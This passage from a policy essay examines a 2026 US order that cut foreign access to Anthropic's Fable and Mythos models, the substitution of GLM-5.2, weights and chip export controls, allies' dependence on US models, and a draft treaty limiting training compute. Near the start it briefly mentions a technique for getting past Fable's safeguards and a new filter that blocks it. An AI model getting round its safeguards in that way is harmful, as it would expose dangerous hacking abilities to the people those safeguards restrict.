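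Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. In the company's later tests, weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from a skill they could get elsewhere. The government may have worried more broadly that a way past Fable's safeguards would eventually expose all of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find such a method.

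The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

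In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government could therefore influence a release without a formal order.

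### Did GLM-5.2 replace Fable?

On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service a new model, GLM-5.2. It published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai advertised the model in *GLM 5.2 FP8* as having "no regional limits".

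Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that this was a market response to the order, not a coincidence. They say the same of an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and one from the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

But a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained overnight. *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that some subscribers had been testing it a couple of days earlier, before or around the time of the order. At most, the order affected the release date and advertising. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, found the Saturday release unusual and suspected it was marketing, but linked it to a different controversy, the one over Anthropic's hidden safeguards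 against some AI research.

The quality of GLM-5.2 is better evidence that customers could switch. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that it narrowly beat Fable in a vote on design work and came second to it in a ranking of web programming. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, it was much further behind. That test gives Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated d points lower than another should win this share of comparisons:

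1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

| Model | AA-Briefcase rating | Expected wins against Fable 5 | Price per million output tokens | Available after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1,587 | | $50 | No, until 1 July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,356 | 21% | $25 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,266 | 14% | $4.40 | Yes, from 13 June |

The best substitute on this test was Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which the order didn't cover. In figures published by Tom's Hardware, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GLM-5.2, a free Chinese download, on both AA-Briefcase and a test of command-line work, although the article says the Chinese model was now the most capable one that many users abroad could legally use. GLM-5.2's main advantage was cost, averaging $2.40 per task on AA-Briefcase, compared with $31 for Fable. A company could also keep its own copy, which no government could switch off.

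There is much less evidence that customers switched. Z.ai's shares rose as much as 42 percent on 22 June, but that reflects investors' expectations. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch. A fair test would compare how many of Fable's customers left Anthropic in June with how many of them were still gone in August.

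GLM-5.2 also matters for the hardware controls, because Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and no Nvidia ones. That would be an impressive way round the chip rules for a company that has been on the Entity List since January 2025. But the chips may still have depended on a foreign factory, because TSMC had supplied dies matching the 910B's through an intermediary. Reuters also reported in November that losing rented chips abroad could delay GLM-5.5, which implies that Z.ai needed more than Huawei could supply.

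### The first control on weights

The government had tried to control finished models once before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The proxy is rough, since DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the threshold.

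The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives theft as a main reason for controlling exports of model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Companies would have needed a licence to send the controlled weights to any country, with some exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, which didn't apply to exports to arms-embargoed countries. The rule would also have covered some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology.

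BIS exempted open-weight models from its controls and put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or over a network. It wanted to keep the weights in secure places while customers around the world used the model. The June order did nearly the opposite, since it cut off customers even though Fable's weights had not moved.

BIS never enforced the weights control, since it announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the whole rule. But the announcement didn't repeal it, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. So the weights control was still in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although Mayer Brown doesn't list it among the letter's legal grounds. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in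 the same rule that restricted rented chips.

The repeal left closed weights with no dedicated export category. The Commerce Department can still send another letter, but a letter to one company does not set a threshold that other companies can use for planning.

### Controlling chips and controlling models

A file of weights is much harder to monitor than a large data centre, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see every request and can stop all of them within hours, as Anthropic did, but it can't easily tell who is sending them. Anthropic had already accused Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts, and users who lie about their employer would also lie about their nationality.

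This makes control of a hosted model fast but hard to limit to particular users. Chip controls took years to affect China because Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable the same evening. But a ban that covers only foreigners needs a working identity check. Without one, either anyone can evade the ban or the model has to be shut down for everybody.

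The June order and chip controls also hurt different groups. Chip controls mostly hurt companies that sell chips and equipment, their Chinese customers, and the data centres in between, while the order hurt Anthropic and its customers in America and allied countries. The order probably had little effect on China, since Anthropic didn't sell Claude there. It briefly stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling Fable, but they could still copy from other American models.

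Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreigners harms research by locking most of the laboratories' engineers out of their best models. They cite an estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. That figure overstates the problem because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, but losing even a fifth of its engineers would noticeably affect a laboratory's work.

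Model controls stop working once a model's weights are published or stolen. A licence requirement can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and an American order to Anthropic has no effect on Z.ai. Hardware controls don't prevent copying either, but anyone with a copy still needs chips to run it. Model controls therefore work best before the weights are released or stolen, while chip controls keep some of their effect afterwards, which is a reason to have both.

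The June order had the same weakness that critics see in chip controls. It restricted two models from one company while other companies sold models that could find the same flaws. A licence system for every leading American developer would have covered more companies, but not Chinese ones.

### Allies who lost access

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), both at the University of Surrey in Britain, examine the order in *Sovereign by necessity?* from the position of countries that have no leading AI laboratory. They argue that advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order showed that the risk of losing access to it, until then theoretical, was real. Companies and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. Ordinary contingency plans hadn't covered this, because they are written for failures that the supplier is able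 and legally allowed to fix.

The AI Diffusion Rule had favoured 18 close allies, but the June order initially exempted none of them. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others the use of GPS, and that possibility alone led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

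The comparison is good on motives but weaker on what allies can do. A navigation satellite stays useful for many years, but a leading model is out of date within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. After five years, staying level would cost between 32 and about 525 times as much. They accept that almost no country can afford this.

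They instead recommend a mix of cheaper measures: negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models, shared regional projects, training and keeping skilled people, better basic security, and enough domestic computing to run models. Most of these are sensible whatever the US government does next. But running models domestically requires accelerators, and the best ones are American designs subject to American export rules. An ally that keeps its own copy of GLM-5.2 depends on chips instead of a service. This is still an improvement, because the US government can block further chip sales but can't easily switch off the chips the ally already has.

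The open models in this plan come mostly from China, which could stop publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski recognise this. They also recognise that the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because attackers still succeed mainly through basic mistakes such as unpatched software. A government that loses Fable for three weeks but installs its software updates is probably safer than one that keeps Fable but doesn't install them.

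Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that orders like this push other countries towards Chinese AI. Their examples are weak, because Singapore's national programme and the developers of the Emirati model K2-Think had both chosen Qwen by the end of 2025, before the order. The argument is still plausible. If Washington issues another order like it, more allies will want an alternative to American models, and each ally that switches will reduce what later orders can achieve.

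### A treaty to close the gaps

Full coverage would need limits on chips, training, research and models at once, in every country that matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so, rather than to keep the United States ahead of China. The two countries would lead the agreement together.

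The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Members would also track new chips from the factory and ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits impossible to check.

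These limits are far stricter than anything in force. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the computation the treaty would allow, and the November rule on rented chips starts at about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the treaty's limit. The chip limit is low so that anyone secretly training a model beyond the treaty's maximum would have to build a larger cluster, which would be easier to find. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 16 H100s would need almost six years to reach that maximum of 10²⁴ operations.

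The draft also addresses ways around chip controls. Smuggling and renting matter less if China has agreed to the same limits and inspects its own data centres. The cap on further training would slow people who download a model and try to improve it. Better training methods are the hardest problem, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, after two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today.

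It is also the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count accelerators, but a new training method may start as a few pages of math and a small experiment on an office computer. A ban would need whistleblowers, surveillance of researchers, and a definition of dangerous research that two rival governments both accept. Ordinary work on making models cheaper to run would often come close to meeting that definition.

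Counting the chips would be difficult too. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find in its first count at Megaspeed could fill more than 3,000 groups of 16, and Megaspeed was just one company with a cooperative supplier. Governments would have to find millions of chips already in use, including those in military and intelligence facilities that neither side wants foreigners to enter. Small hidden groups of chips would be poor for training models but could run existing ones. In 8-bit form, GLM-5.2's weights fit on 10 H100s, well under the limit.

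Scher and colleagues wanted their agreement to stop dangerous progress while letting people keep the safe AI of late 2025. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The second problem has already grown. By December 2026, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at hacking as the Mythos model that the US government had tried to keep from foreigners in June. A treaty signed now could slow the training of K3.1 Pro's successor, but removing the hacking ability already available would require finding and deleting every copy of K3.1 Pro.
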